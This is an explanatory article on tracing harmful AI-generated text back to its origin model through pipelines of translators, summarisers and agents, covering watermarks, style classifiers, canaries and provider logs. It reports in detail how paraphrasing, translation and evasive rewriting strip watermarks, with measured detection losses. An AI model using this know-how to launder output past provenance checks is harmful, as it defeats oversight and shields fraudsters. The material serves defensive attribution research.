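# Tracing Harmful AI Output to Its Source After Other Models Have Rewritten It

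## What rewriting does to evidence of origin

Attribution of AI output means establishing which model, agent, account or person produced a given text. This is fairly simple when one model writes the text and the investigator receives it unchanged. But many systems now pass text through a pipeline, a chain of models in which one drafts, another translates or condenses, and an agent (a model connected to tools that let it act as well as write) sends or publishes the result. The model that first produced the content is the origin model, and the models that rework it afterwards are intermediaries. To find the source of harmful content, an investigator has to trace it back past every intermediary.

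In a hypothetical chain of four AI systems, model A drafts a fraud script in English and model B translates it into Spanish. Model C cuts the translation down to a short summary, and agent D posts that summary word for word on a social network. A different company runs each system, and the investigator has only D's post.

The case is fictional, but real operations have included similar elements. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that combined manual ChatGPT prompting with an automated chatbot. The scammers also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. The report also describes an influence operator who edited status reports with ChatGPT while the wider operation used locally deployed models.

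The investigator can see the Spanish wording, the time of posting, the social-media account and perhaps, with the platform's help, an internet address. The investigator can't see the English draft or the prompt behind it, and the post may contain no sign that an English draft ever existed. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the victim sees the harm but not the model calls behind it, while the provider, the company that hosts the model, sees the calls and the account that made them but not what happened afterwards.

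In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) trained a classifier on word frequencies to tell which of seven models had written a passage about financial risk. It was right 98.7% of the time on untouched passages, 96.7% after translation into another language and back, 53.1% after a paraphrase by a different model, and 29.0% after a rewrite in the style of company filings. Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. Accuracy in telling machine text from human text stayed close to perfect throughout. The investigator could therefore probably establish from the wording that a machine wrote D's post, but would have much weaker evidence for naming model A. Even the first conclusion needs some caution, because the human texts were extracts from filings while the machine texts were summaries, which may have made them easier to separate.

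### Four questions inside "who made this?"

- Which model? In the example the origin model is A, although C chose the words that readers saw.
- Which running agent? One model can drive thousands of agents at once, each with its own task and tools. D is one of them.
- Which customer account? Providers record model calls against accounts, and the example involves up to four accounts at four companies.
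- Which legal person? Somebody, an individual or a firm, answers for what the agent did. Usually this is the operator, who builds and runs it.

Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. Suppose model A put a watermark in its draft (a statistical signal that someone with the right key can read later) and the signal was still readable in D's post. The investigator could then identify model A but not the customer, since all of the provider's customers use the same model. Chocron and colleagues raise this objection against watermarks and against identifying signals that developers build into a model's internals. It also applies to recognising a model by its style, which all customers share. The objection does not hold for every watermark, however. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent its own key, so the watermark identifies the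 agent as well as the model. Someone still has to keep a register that links keys to agents, and another record that links agents to people.

Identifying the account does not show who was using it either. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that the company banned a network of ChatGPT accounts used to generate and translate messages to scam targets. Some conversations mentioned workers' debts, apparent detention and escape attempts. The person typing may have been a trafficking victim working under threat, and OpenAI could not determine each person's circumstances.

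Agents raise the same difficulty. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that hands a task to a second agent, which calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log records the second agent's call but omits the agent that delegated the task. A victim can also know a great deal about what an agent did but nothing about its owner, as in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When several models each contributed to a harm, it may be correct to trace it to more than one of them.

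### Why no rewriting step adds evidence

Model B receives only model A's draft, so anything B's translation reveals about A must already have been in the draft. Model C receives only the translation. Each step can remove some of the evidence about A, and later steps cannot restore it.

*Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) explains that information disappears when different messages converge on the same message. Suppose model A tends to write "kindly confirm" where another model writes "please confirm", and model B translates both as "por favor, confirme". Someone reading the Spanish can't use that habit to tell the two models apart, however good their tools.

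Information theory has an exact form of this, the data-processing inequality. Let O be the identity of the origin model, X the English draft, Y the Spanish translation and Z the summary that D posts. The mutual information I(O;X), measured in bits, is the amount by which reading X reduces uncertainty about O. If O affects Z only through X and Y, then

I(O;Z) ≤ I(O;Y) ≤ I(O;X).

The proof is short. The information that draft and translation carry together about the origin splits in two ways:

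I(O;X) + I(O;Y|X) = I(O;Y) + I(O;X|Y).

B works from the draft alone, so the translation adds no information about the origin once the draft is known, and I(O;Y|X) is zero. It follows that I(O;Y) = I(O;X) − I(O;X|Y). The last term is never negative, and it measures what the translation lost, which is the information about the origin that someone with the Spanish could still get from the draft. The same steps applied to Y and Z give the other half.

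A hypothetical example shows how fast rewriting can remove evidence of origin. Suppose two origin models are equally likely and one habit of phrasing identifies the right one with certainty, so the draft carries 1 bit of information about its origin. If the translator replaces that habit with the other model's one time in ten, the translation carries 0.53 bits. If the summariser then does the same, the post carries 0.32 bits.

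A secret key lets an investigator read a signal that others would miss, but rewriting can still only weaken that signal. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a conditional version of the inequality to bound how much private information leaks from one end of a chain of agents to the other. The conditional version holds given any side information under which the chain still runs one way. A watermark key meets this condition if the intermediaries do not have it.

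The inequality puts an upper limit on the evidence that remains after rewriting, but experiments are needed to measure how quickly the evidence falls below that limit. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) paraphrased texts repeatedly and found that classifier performance dropped most at the first paraphrase and progressively less at later ones.

A detector can fail even when the evidence is still in the text. When Armstrong trained a different classifier on examples of the same kinds of rewriting, its accuracy on those rewrites was between 99.3% and 99.8%, so most of the evidence that the first classifier missed had survived. Accuracy on style rewriting was only 83.4% when the training left it out, so an investigator who has not seen the rewriter's habits does worse. Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani (2026) found something similar with watermarks in *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark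 Detection in Machine-Generated Text*. They paraphrased watermarked texts eight times and scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random watermarked text above a random unmarked one. Several existing deep-learning detectors fell to between 41% and 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A new detector that looked for parts of the text where the watermark signal survived reached 91.2% on passages of 1,500 tokens (words or parts of words).

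All of this applies to evidence contained in the text itself, such as watermarks and style fingerprints, the unplanned habits of wording and structure by which a model's text can be recognised. An output log is the provider's stored record of a model's inputs and outputs, and it does not pass through the rewriter. Provider A may still have the English draft with a time and an account attached, and nothing that B or C does can alter that record. Signed records of who handed what to whom do not pass through the rewriter either. *ConCise* (2026) draws a related contrast within a single question-answering system, between a summary that loses early facts as the system keeps rewriting it and an append-only list of conclusions that is never compressed again. The right log entry can be hard to find, since a search for D's Spanish sentences will not match an English draft.

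### Ordinary and evasive intermediaries

Most rewriting is routine and isn't meant to conceal anything. Long-running agents fill their context windows, and a standard remedy is context compaction, which Anthropic's *Compaction* documentation describes as replacing stale content with short summaries. UK AISI's *Compaction* page describes the same feature in Inspect, a toolkit for testing models. By default, the web-reading tool in the Strands Agents toolkit gives a page to a separate analyst agent, and the main agent never receives the full page. According to *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), a common design keeps a running summary and writes each version from the previous one. A pipeline that appears from outside to have four steps may therefore have many more.

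An evasive intermediary is one that somebody inserts or instructs to hide the source. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a crude example, in which a scam network either asked ChatGPT to remove the long dashes from its messages or removed them by hand, apparently because people online had been treating the dashes as a sign of AI writing.

Rewriting meant to hide a text's source can do less damage to the evidence than rewriting for style. When Armstrong tried a rewrite intended to defeat source detection, the word-based classifier still identified the right model 46.9% of the time. That fell to 29.0% with the style rewrite, which only asked for the register of a company filing. The effect of translation also varied by language. Nian and colleagues translated text with per-agent watermarks into French and back, which lowered the accuracy of assigning words to agents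 by at most 2.4 percentage points. Going through Chinese lowered it by 5.3 points.

Rewriting seems to hide a text's origin more when the rewriter has information about what the investigator is looking for than when it is merely trying to evade detection. Chocron and colleagues tested canaries, distinctive content that an investigator places where an agent will read it so that the agent's provider can search its logs for that content. The sturdier kind uses properties such as a caller's mood or way of talking instead of fixed strings. In conversations, the provider's search found 96.4% of the marked sessions when nobody interfered and 83.1% when an intermediary rephrased everything without a list of the candidate properties. When the intermediary had the list, the search found 19.2%. On web pages, which repeat the same properties in many places, the search found 93.9% even when the intermediary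 had the list. Armstrong's evasive rewriter had been told that someone was analysing style but had no access to the detector, which may be why it hindered detection no more than an ordinary change of register did.

### Two error rates

An investigator needs two rates for any test, and percentages like these give only one of them. The true-positive rate is the share of genuine cases the test catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases it wrongly flags.

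*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports how well a test detected a watermark after another model had paraphrased the text. The test caught 34.9% of marked texts from one model and 57.0% from another, and flagged at most 1.1% of innocent texts that had been paraphrased the same way. At rates of 57.0% and 1.1%, a test of 1,000 posts, 100 of them marked, would catch 57 marked posts, miss 43, and wrongly flag about 10 of the 900 innocent ones. If the same 100 marked posts were among 10,000, the test would still catch 57 at those rates but would wrongly flag about 109, so most of the flagged posts would be innocent.

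Investigators can usually move a threshold to get fewer false matches and more misses, or the reverse. In the web-page trials by Chocron and colleagues, a search that required four of five planted properties found 96.9% of marked pages and wrongly matched 10.6% of unmarked ones. Requiring all five lowered those rates to 86.3% and 2.0%.

### Four answers

Advocates of watermarking want the model to mark its text as it writes. Mansouri and colleagues favour this because the test for the mark uses a secret key and its false-positive rate can be controlled. Nian, Cao and colleagues extend watermarking to text that several agents wrote together. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the test could detect the watermark for almost all human paraphrasers once it had about 800 tokens, or 500 words, of their text, but a post like D's is likely to be shorter.

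Other researchers propose identifying the model by its writing habits, which requires nothing from the provider. Armstrong builds on work by Uchendu et al. and Munir et al., who reported strong results with this approach under controlled conditions.

Chocron and colleagues propose searching the providers' logs instead, because only the provider can connect a model call to an account. Their method does not cover agents whose operators run the model on their own machines.

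The remaining group of researchers wants agents to carry IDs and sign what they pass on. *Auditable Agents*, by Nian, Yuan and colleagues, discusses the main proponents. Chan and colleagues set out measures to make deployed agents visible to overseers, and South and colleagues propose signed tokens that record what a person has authorised an agent to do. In the example, these records would lead from D back to A only if all four companies kept them, including whichever one is working for the fraudster.

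## How token watermarks work and why rewriting weakens them

A token watermark uses a secret rule to influence which token a model picks at each step. Anyone who knows the rule can later check whether a text follows it more often than expected by chance. Proponents favour watermarks because the signal is in the text itself, so an investigator doesn't have to find the right company and rely on its having kept records.

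Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed the scheme that later studies usually take as their baseline. They wanted a test that would work on a fragment of the output, without access to the model, and with a known chance of error. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, a follow-up from the same group, argues that most machine text used to be undetectable, but that watermarked text can be detected unless somebody makes an effort to hide it. This argument is weaker for pipelines, where a translator or summariser routinely replaces most of the words.

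### The green-list scheme

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The vocabulary often has 50,000 tokens or more. The green-list scheme adds a few steps before each draw:

1. A hash function, which turns any input into a fixed but random-looking number, processes the preceding token. In the private version it also uses a secret key.
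2. The resulting number seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list holds a share γ of the tokens.
3. The software adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. The model draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and δ is 2. When many words are about equally likely, the green half of the vocabulary gets 88% of the probability instead of 50%. When a red word has a 99% probability, the model still picks it at least 93% of the time. The scheme therefore affects the text mainly where the model has several likely words to choose from. A simpler version that banned red tokens outright could stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

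To test a text, the detector repeats the first two steps at each position and counts the green tokens. A writer who knows nothing of the lists should hit green a share γ of the time. With G green tokens out of T, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ)).

This is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z is above 4, which should happen to about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. They tested this threshold on about 500 passages of 200 tokens, generated with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. OPT-1.3B, a small open-weight model, wrote the passages from news prompts. A passage needed at least 129 green tokens to exceed the threshold, and the average passage had 159.5. The test detected 98.4% of the passages.

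Most of the misses were passages with low entropy, meaning that the model had little choice of words. These were often near-copies of human text that the model had memorised. After the researchers set aside the quarter of passages with the lowest entropy, the test caught every one that remained. They also proved that the expected green count is at least

γαTS / (1 + (α−1)γ), where α = e^δ.

S is the "spike entropy", a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary. It averaged 0.807 in this experiment, which gives a minimum of 142.2 green tokens, and the real passages contained more than that.

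The false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000 assumes that the tokens are independent, which they aren't in ordinary prose. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name collects another green token each time. Counting each word pair only once helps, but *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) says this may not be enough, because some word sequences are more common than others, which can make unmarked text score too high or too low. *WoE Wrote It?* measured a related problem in a watermark with a fixed green list. A threshold meant to flag 1% of innocent texts, but set only on the unmarked model's own writing, flagged 4.7% of human texts. Setting the threshold on four kinds of innocent text, including human writing, brought the rate for each kind close to 1%.

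### How the signal decays

Suppose model A in the earlier example put a green-list watermark in its fraud script, with γ = 0.5. The English draft has 200 tokens and 140 of them are green, so

z = (140 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 40 / 7.07 = 5.7.

That is well above 4. Suppose a rewriter keeps the length the same but leaves only 30% of the signal. The draft's green share was 20 percentage points above chance, and 30% of that is 6 points, so the expected green share falls from 70% to 56%. The expected count is then 112, and z is 1.7.

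More text can make up for a weaker signal. If p is the expected green share, the length at which z reaches a given value on average is

T = z²γ(1−γ) / (p−γ)².

For z = 4 and p = 0.56, this comes to about 1,100 tokens. Long chains of rewriters require much more text because the excess of green tokens is squared in the denominator, so halving it quadruples the number of tokens needed. If a second rewriter also leaves 30% of the signal it receives, only 9% of the original remains, and the investigator needs about 12,300 tokens.

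These are averages, and individual texts vary around them by about one standard deviation. A text of 1,100 tokens therefore has only an even chance of exceeding the threshold. At 200 tokens, the test would catch about 96% of untouched drafts but only about 1% of rewritten ones. If the threshold were lowered until the test flagged 1% of unwatermarked texts, the rate most benchmarks use, it would catch about 26% of rewritten texts at that length.

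A summary weakens the signal and also shortens the text. At 56% green, a 50-token summary gives a z of about 0.85. Even without rewriting, 50 tokens at 70% green would give only 2.8, so D's post could be too short to test, regardless of how B and C had changed it.

The signal decays this quickly because the green list depends on the preceding token. If model A wrote "transfer the funds" and a rewriter changes it to "send the money", the word "money" is green only by chance, since the rewriter chose it without access to the lists. The word "the" survives, but it now follows "send", so the detector checks it against a different list. A word still counts as evidence only if the word before it also survives. If a rewriter kept each word independently with a probability of 55%, about 30% of the pairs, and so about 30% of the signal, would survive. Real paraphrasers tend to keep whole phrases,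 which preserves more pairs.

*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* argues that watermarks can survive rewriting because of those leftover phrases. A rewriter without the key can't be sure of removing the watermark unless it avoids every word sequence in the original, and even a slight excess of green tokens becomes detectable in a long enough text. Translation leaves far less of this evidence. Names, figures and web addresses may stay unchanged, but they carry little of the watermark because the model usually had few alternatives when generating them. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) adds that differences in script and in how languages divide into words change the evidence a detector receives.

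A variant called Unigram slows the decay by using the same green list at every position, so a green word that survives rewriting still counts as green whatever precedes it. However, someone who collects enough marked text can work out which words are on the list. Making each list depend on several preceding tokens hides the rule better but makes the watermark easier to disrupt by rewriting.

### SynthID-Text

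In 2024, Google DeepMind published a different token watermark, SynthID-Text, in *Nature*. The company has used SynthID on text from its Gemini models since that year, according to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*. The green-list scheme changes the model's probabilities, whereas SynthID-Text changes only how the software draws from them.

It does this with tournament sampling. For a tournament of m rounds, the software draws 2^m candidates for the next token from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed. A secret key and the last few tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate in each round. Candidates are paired, and the one with the higher score advances, with ties broken at random. The winners are paired again under a new set of scores, and the last one left becomes the next token.

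For example, a model continuing "The weather today was cold and" might draw "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "damp". In round one, "overcast" scores 1 and the others score 0, so "overcast" beats the first "grey". The second "grey" ties with "damp" and wins the random tie-break. In round two, "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" scores 0, so the model writes "grey". With another key or other preceding words, "overcast" could have won. Both members of a pair are equally likely to win when the scores are random, so across many keys each word appears as often as it would without the watermark.

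Someone with the key can recompute the scores of every token in a text and average them. In unmarked text the average should be about one half, and in marked text it is higher because high scores win. If two draws turn out to be the same word with probability c, the chance that the first-round winner scores 1 is

1/2 + (1−c)/4.

This average score is close to three quarters when the model has many good options and one half when it has only one. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", where only "Mathematica" can follow, so the watermark has no choice to influence. Code generally carries less of the watermark for the same reason. Rewriting weakens SynthID-Text in much the same way as it weakens the green list, because replacement words score one half on average and surviving words get new scores when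 the words before them change.

Part of the appeal for companies is that readers don't notice the watermark. Anthropic reports that Google DeepMind served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and found no significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use a version of SynthID-Text in Claude, partly to meet new EU rules. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic commits to marking text from every model launched in the EU since 2 August 2026, starting on the day of launch, with older models to follow.

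Detection has not opened up as quickly. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) found that Google's tools for Gemini text returned only a yes or no, without a confidence value. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it would soon offer a detection service. In November 2026, Stellman wrote in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still could not test for Claude's mark. Watermarking spares the investigator a search through the provider's records, but someone with the key still has to run the test, and for now that is usually the provider.

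### Measured losses

The first large tests were encouraging. In 2023, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* used GPT-3.5 and Dipper, a paraphrasing model, to rewrite green-list text from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The AUC was above 0.999 before rewriting. Afterward, it stayed above 0.85 for passages of about 200 tokens and above 0.9 for passages that were originally 600 tokens long. The 800-token result for human paraphrasers came from 14 graduate students who competed for gift certificates by trying to remove the watermark. That result used a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. A detector with an AUC of 0.9 can still have a low detection rate at a strict threshold, and later studies have mostly reported the detection rate itself.

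*Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (2024) tested three watermarks on 200-token answers and found that translation sharply weakened all of them. The watermarks survived translation into a closely related language no better than translation into a distant one.

*Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared ten watermarks under the same conditions. The table gives its results for three of them on text from Qwen2.5-14B, with Dipper as the paraphraser and a separate model translating the text into French and back. It also includes the August 2026 results from *WoE Wrote It?*, whose detection rates after paraphrase appeared earlier.

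| Study | Watermark | Rewriting | False-positive rate | Detected before | Detected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Green list | Paraphrase | 1% | 99.3% | 48.5% |
| Liang and colleagues | Green list | French and back | 1% | 99.3% | 22.2% |
| Liang and colleagues | SynthID-Text | Paraphrase | 1% | 99.8% | 49.8% |
| Liang and colleagues | SynthID-Text | French and back | 1% | 99.8% | 23.2% |
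| Liang and colleagues | Unigram | Paraphrase | 1% | 99.3% | 87.7% |
| Liang and colleagues | Unigram | French and back | 1% | 99.3% | 92.1% |
| *WoE Wrote It?* | Expert-based, OLMoE | Paraphrase | at most 1.1% | 95.3% | 34.9% |
| *WoE Wrote It?* | Expert-based, DeepSeek | Paraphrase | at most 1.1% | 91.6% | 57.0% |

SynthID-Text did about as well as the green list, which makes sense because both depend on the preceding tokens. Unigram held up much better, as expected from its fixed list, but its result for French may not carry over to other languages. *Evaluating the Robustness and Accuracy of Text Watermarking Under Real-World Cross-Lingual Manipulations* (2025) found that Unigram's detectability after translation varied considerably by language, while the green list gave more uniform results. A round trip is also a milder test than the fraud example, because translating back into English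 restores many of the original words, while Model B's translation stays in Spanish.

The models in today's pipelines rewrite far more fluently than Dipper, which dates from 2023. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase 100 detected texts for each watermark, a single pass brought every detection rate below 30%. Unigram was among the more resilient watermarks, but its rate fell below 15% after a few more rounds. Detection also depends on which model wrote the original text. Under one paraphrasing attack in this study, the test caught 85.8% of green-list texts from one model and 33.4% from another. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, single out this gap as a problem for courts. An expert witness would need a stable error rate for the particular text in evidence.

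Tamim and Khan's own experiment had the worst results for watermarks. They used a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to paraphrase texts marked with the green list, Unigram or an open-source copy of SynthID-Text. Paraphrasing removed the mark from every green-list and Unigram text that the detector had caught beforehand, and from 98.3% of such SynthID-Text texts. Their SynthID-Text detector also flagged 5.4% of paraphrased human texts.

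These results provide little evidence about how a well-tuned watermark would perform. Before any rewriting, the detectors caught only 9 of 30 green-list texts, 5 of 30 Unigram texts and 6 of 30 SynthID-Text texts, whereas Liang and colleagues caught almost all of theirs, so the marks were evidently weak to begin with. The removal rates also come from repeated paraphrases of those few texts. For the green list, all 100 removals out of 100 came from only nine original texts. Google's production system has its own settings and detector and may perform differently, but outsiders have had to test open-source versions instead.

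*WoE Wrote It?* gives better evidence about paraphrasing because its watermark was strong beforehand and its test sets were larger. The watermark works on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks called experts. The researchers trained a preference for green tokens into three experts, so the watermark remains even if someone steals the model and runs it without watermarking software. To test a text, the owner runs it through their own copy of the model, finds the points where those experts were active and counts the green tokens that follow. The test texts were 300 tokens long, and Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, paraphrased them. Paraphrasing weakens the watermark by replacing green tokens and by changing which experts the owner's copy activates.

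This scheme also detects shorter texts less often. Even without rewriting, *WoE Wrote It?* detected only about half of the texts at 100 tokens. At 50 tokens, roughly the length of D's post, it detected 32.7% of the texts from OLMoE and 25.1% of those from DeepSeek.

Of these experiments, the 2023 tests came closest to real summarisation, though unintentionally, because GPT-3.5 often summarised long passages when asked to paraphrase them. It sometimes cut more than half of the text, and passages of 1,000 tokens came back at about 300. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* notes that the shortening made the watermark harder to detect, which fits the calculation above.

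An investigator can partly overcome the length problem by pooling several texts from the same source, as *WoE Wrote It?* suggests. In the worked example, 22 posts of 50 tokens would supply the 1,100 tokens needed for an even chance of detection. Pooling works only if the same marked model drafted all the posts. Posts from a scam account that repeats nearly the same message would add little, because the test should count each repeated phrase only once.

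### Whose mark survives

Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove Claude's watermark completely but that replacing every word will. It gives no detection rates for the cases in between. It also says it is arguable whether a completely rewritten text still counts as AI-generated. That may be reasonable when a person rewrites the text, but in a pipeline another model rewrites it, so the result is still AI-generated.

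The model that rewrites a text may also add its own watermark. A translation by Claude carries Claude's watermark whoever wrote the original, because Claude generated every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers could add an AI watermark to their own writing by having Claude clean it up or translate it. The risk seems small for light proofreading, since Anthropic says that a handful of corrections may be too few to register.

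In the fraud example, suppose models A, B and C all watermark their output with different keys. C wrote the summary's wording, so C's mark is the most likely to be readable in D's post, if the post is long enough. A positive test would then identify an intermediary that may only have shortened a text. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

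A watermark can also spread to models that never had one. *WoE Wrote It?* trained an ordinary model on text from the marked OLMoE model. The test then flagged 79.2% of the new model's writing, compared with 1.4% for a similar model trained on unmarked output. This helps owners detect copies of a stolen model, but it also means that a harmful text with a genuine mark may have come from a different model that learned from the marked one.

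## Watermarks built to survive rewriting or to name the agent

A rewriter weakens a token watermark by replacing the words that carry it. Sentence-level watermarks, also called semantic watermarks, tie the signal to the meaning of each sentence, which a faithful paraphrase should preserve. Other designs give each agent its own mark, so that a positive test identifies the agent as well as the model. Doing both at once is hard because picking one agent out of thousands takes a stronger signal than a yes-or-no test, and rewriting weakens the signal.

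### Putting the signal in the meaning

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SemStamp*, proposed what they believed was the first sentence-level watermark designed to resist paraphrasing. It relies on a sentence encoder, a model that converts a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so "transfer the funds today" and "send the money today" should end up close together. The scheme works sentence by sentence:

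1. Three secret planes divide the space of embeddings into eight regions.
2. The region of the previous sentence determines which two of the eight regions are permitted for the next one.
3. The model writes a candidate sentence, and the encoder computes its embedding.
4. The software keeps the candidate if it falls in a permitted region and isn't too close to a boundary. Otherwise the model tries again.

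The model wrote 13.8 candidates on average for each one the software kept, which made generation about 21 times slower. To test a text, the detector counts the sentences in permitted regions and computes the z-score used for green tokens, with sentences in place of tokens.

A sentence in an unmarked text has roughly a one in four chance of landing in a permitted region. Even if every sentence lands in one, a text needs four sentences to bring the probability of a coincidence below 1%, and eight to bring it below 3 in 100,000, the probability at the z = 4 threshold. D's 50-token post would have only two or three sentences.

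Hou and colleagues tested passages of 200 tokens at a false-positive rate of 1%. After GPT-3.5 had paraphrased each sentence separately, they detected between 33.9% and 55.0% of SemStamp passages, depending on the type of text, and between 17.2% and 27.3% of green-list passages. When the paraphrases kept fewer of the original word pairs, detection fell to between 4.4% and 19.3% for green-list passages but stayed above 31% for SemStamp. SemStamp's signal therefore seems to depend less on exact wording, although the test still missed about half or more of its paraphrased passages.

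### Merged, split and reordered sentences

Those paraphrases left the sentences in their original order. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that SemStamp isn't robust to changes between sentences, because the permitted regions for each sentence depend on the one before it. Suppose model A writes four sentences, and the detector checks the pairs 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. If a rewriter swaps sentences 2 and 3, the detector checks 1–3, 3–2 and 2–4, and none of the original pairs is left. Merging sentences 2 and 3 destroys all three pairs too. Splitting sentence 2 in half leaves only 3–4.

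In *AliMark*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 paraphrase 500 texts, and most came back with a different number of sentences. Their watermark uses one long secret string of bits, and each sentence in turn is meant to match the next eight bits, regardless of what the previous sentence was. The software reads eight bits from a sentence by checking which side of each of eight secret planes its embedding falls on. The model writes 64 candidates for each sentence, and the software picks one with the most matching bits.

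The AliMark detector aligns the bits it reads with the secret string. It deducts eight points for each missing or extra sentence, and one point for each wrong bit in a sentence that is in the right place. It also tries each version of the text made by merging two neighbouring sentences or splitting one sentence in half, and keeps the best score. It can undo only one merge or split at a time, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation.

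At a false-positive rate of 1%, AliMark detected 60.2% of texts based on book summaries after GPT-3.5 had rewritten them as a whole, and 55.8% after Dipper had. On web text, it detected 36.0% and 37.0%, respectively. SemStamp detected between 12.7% and 20.3% in the same tests.

Gumma, Majumdar and Poria (2026), in *SEMFIELD*, ignore sentence order altogether. Their secret key sets a direction ω in the space of embeddings. If A is the sum of the embeddings of all the sentences in a text, the text's score is

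Z = ω·A / |A|.

This score measures how closely the text as a whole points in the secret direction. The model writes 64 candidates for each sentence, and the software keeps the one that raises the score most. Reordering intact sentences doesn't change the score, because a sum doesn't depend on order. Repeating a sentence doesn't add false evidence either, because dividing by the length of A cancels the repetition. Merging or splitting sentences can still change the score, because it changes the embeddings.

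A variant called SemField-PL uses either ω or its opposite, whichever suits the first sentence better. The table gives detection rates from Gumma and colleagues' tests on 500 news texts written by Qwen3-1.7B, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Pegasus and Parrot paraphrase one sentence at a time, while Dipper and Qwen3.8-27B, a recent language model, rewrite the whole text.

| Watermark | No rewriting | Pegasus | Parrot | Dipper | Qwen3.8-27B |
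|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 99.6% | 80.4% | 88.4% | 45.4% | 10.6% |
| SynthID-Text | 99.8% | 59.2% | 70.6% | 19.2% | 11.2% |
| SemStamp | 98.2% | 72.4% | 80.0% | 31.0% | 8.8% |
| AliMark | 99.4% | 80.6% | 88.4% | 47.4% | 37.0% |
| SemField-PL | 99.6% | 94.6% | 95.8% | 85.8% | 76.0% |

After Qwen3.8-27B rewrote texts from two other models, SemField-PL detected 66.4% and 69.2% of them. *SAMark* (2026), another watermark that doesn't depend on the preceding sentence, came closest, detecting between 60.2% and 67.2% across the three models. When Gumma and colleagues fixed the thresholds in advance on 10,000 unmarked documents, as a working detector would have to, SemField-PL still performed well, but SAMark's detection rate fell below 50%.

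SemField-PL also detected at least 79% of texts after 80% of their sentences were removed. This is encouraging for summaries, although a summariser usually also rewords what it keeps. Adding unrelated text reduced detection more, to between 21% and 29% when unmarked sentences made up 80% of a document.

The comparisons between watermarks are less certain than these figures suggest, because each team tested its rivals' methods itself. With OPT-1.3B as the writer and Pegasus as the paraphraser, Hou and colleagues detected the green-list watermark in 82.1% of news texts, and Gumma and colleagues detected it in 72.4%. Li and colleagues detected it in 1.0% of texts from the same web collection, which suggests that their set-up differed. *PMark* (2025) reports that detection of one version of its sentence-level watermark stayed above 75% after GPT-3.5 paraphrased whole passages. Li and colleagues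 measured less than 30% for PMark, but they may have used another version.

All of these tests used small models, and all the paraphrases were in English. An encoder trained on several languages might place a Spanish translation close to its English original, but Gumma and colleagues built and tested SemField only for English. They also warn that it may not suit languages without clear sentence boundaries.

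### Marks that carry an identifier

A multi-bit watermark encodes a number, such as a customer or session ID, instead of only showing whether text is watermarked. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 identities, and 24 bits about 16.8 million. Longer numbers require more text. *Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) reports that an earlier method by Yoo et al. recovered a 16-bit number from 73.6% of 200-token texts, a 24-bit number from 30.4% and a 32-bit number from 8.4%.

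Janas and colleagues encode each number as a longer string of bits, called a codeword, so that the number can be recovered even if some bits are wrong. The software splits the vocabulary in half at each token, as in the green-list scheme, but the next bit of the codeword decides which half gets a large boost. The detector reads one bit from each token and looks for the nearest codeword in a stored list. With a 24-bit number and 127 tokens of text, it found the right codeword at least 97.5% of the time for four base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

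Agents generally run on instruction-tuned models, which have fewer likely words to choose from at each step. On two such models, the detector recovered 61.6% and 76.4% of the numbers from 127-token texts, and 90.6% and 96.7% from 200-token texts. A 32-bit number would need a list of about 64 gigabytes, so Janas and colleagues suggest splitting it into two 16-bit halves and putting both in a 256-token text.

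Their robustness tests changed only 10% of the tokens. Inserting random words at that rate reduced recovery to nearly 60%. They left out heavy paraphrasing by other models, arguing that someone able to do that could generate a new, unmarked text instead. That is reasonable for a deliberate attacker, but it doesn't cover the routine rewriting in a pipeline.

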